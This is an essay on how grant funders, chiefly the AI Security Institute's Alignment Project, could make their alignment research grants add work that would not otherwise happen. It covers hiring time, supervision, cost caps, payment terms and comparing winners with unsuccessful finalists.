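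Grants from the Alignment Project lasted one year by default, and the institute expected work to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement, although hiring a postdoc often takes months. When applicants complained, the institute said that they could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a good proposal solely because it needed time to hire. Applicants who already had a suitable team still had an advantage, and those teams were more likely to have been doing related work.

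Supervision is another reason to fund some professors. New researchers need someone to suggest problems and catch mistakes, and a young field has few people who can do this. SPAR, a programme that matches aspiring researchers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one with the Berkeley professor Dawn Song as a mentor. A funder that supported only junior researchers could run out of good supervisors.

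A professor who enters alignment can train students for decades. Suppose her grant adds 1.6 papers directly, and she also begins to supervise two students who later write four alignment papers each. If both students would otherwise have chosen another subject, the total gain is 9.6 papers. If they came to her because they already wanted to work on alignment, they would probably have written most of those eight papers under another supervisor. Students who seek out an alignment professor are especially likely to have had that interest already, so funders should not count every student she trains as a gain.

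The long-run benefit also depends on whether the student stays. A one-year grant pays for less than a third of a four-year doctorate, and the Alignment Project would pay for doctoral students only for the duration of the project it funded. A professor who takes on a student for alignment must therefore find the rest of the money elsewhere. This favours professors who already have other grants, the group in which the NIH studies found small gains.

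### Designing a call to add more

The simplest way for a funder to increase additionality is to ask applicants about it. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, a smaller programme for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project addressed additionality less directly. Applicants had to justify why they needed financial help and declare any other funding for their projects, but the five published selection criteria did not include additionality.

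Asking takes almost no effort, but every applicant has a reason to give the answer the funder wants. Reviewers could check the answer against a list of the applicant's current and pending grants, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015, and against her recent papers. They could also ask who would work on the project, whether those people already have jobs in the group, and what they would do if the proposal failed. This would take applicants and reviewers more time, and if reviewers didn't check the answers, it would penalise honest applicants.

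Funders could also reward the expected change in someone's work rather than the share already devoted to alignment. Schmidt Sciences gives priority for its largest grants to projects that are a main focus for the lead investigator. This discourages professors from adding a small side project to a busy laboratory, but it may also favour people who already work mainly on alignment. Under the formula, a professor who keeps 80 percent of her work on alignment adds 0.8 papers, while one who goes from 10 to 50 percent adds 6.1 (15 × 0.50 − 14 × 0.10). The first will usually look safer, and the second may write worse papers at first or not make the change she promised.

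Paying for new people would reduce the risk of funding work that was already under way. A call could require professors to spend most of the money on new staff hired for the project, and allow six months for hiring. Start-up money for new faculty, which Open Philanthropy offered, could have a longer effect because it reaches people while they are deciding what their laboratory will study. Both approaches would delay the research, which matters if a funder thinks powerful AI systems may arrive within a few years. Some of the new faculty may have planned to study alignment anyway, or may leave for industry.

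A funder could reach more junior researchers by reserving awards for them, as AI2050 does, and letting them apply before they have found a host. It could also pay for training and give less weight to past work in the field. These changes would probably produce more failed projects. Reviewers would have less evidence about applicants, and the funder would have to find supervisors. Reserving awards would not raise additionality much if most went to junior researchers who were already committed to alignment and had other offers.

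The Alignment Project normally paid grantees monthly, after they had spent the money. This favours organisations with other funding, because a large university can cover the first bills but a small non-profit may not be able to. Paying in advance would help applicants with no other funding, but the funder would risk losing money if a project failed. The AI Security Institute allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases.

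Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, the money that universities charge for buildings and administration, to 10 percent. If the limit is a percentage of direct costs, a $1 million grant leaves about $909,000 for research, compared with $667,000 at a rate of 50 percent. The lower rate buys more research only if the university pays the remaining costs from money that would not have supported research. The limit may also deter poorer institutions, whose researchers probably have the fewest alternatives.

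A funder should not choose projects only because nobody else would fund them, since such projects may be bad. Suppose a leading professor's project is worth 10 units and has a 30 percent chance of needing the grant to go ahead, while a newcomer's is worth 4 units and has a 70 percent chance. The expected gains are 3.0 and 2.8 units, so the professor's grant is better even though it would probably make no difference. If the professor's chance were 25 percent, the newcomer's grant would be better. Reviewers can rarely estimate these chances that precisely, so a modest preference for projects that need the grant is easier to defend than a strict rule.

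The Alignment Project could provide some of the missing evidence at little cost. The AI Security Institute could measure the share of each person's research that concerns alignment, before and after the funding decision, and compare the change among the project's 60 winners with the change among its 41 unsuccessful finalists. If the change has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a difference of about 12 points between the groups would be statistically significant. The comparison could miss a shift like the professor's, from 10 to 20 percent, but would easily detect one like the postdoc's.

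The comparison would have some flaws. Reviewers did not choose the winners at random, and each finalist had worked with one of the institute's researchers for several weeks to improve the proposal. That help may have drawn some of the unsuccessful finalists into alignment research, which would make the grants look less effective than they were. It would also be useful to know if the help had this effect, since a few weeks of expert advice cost much less than £450,000.
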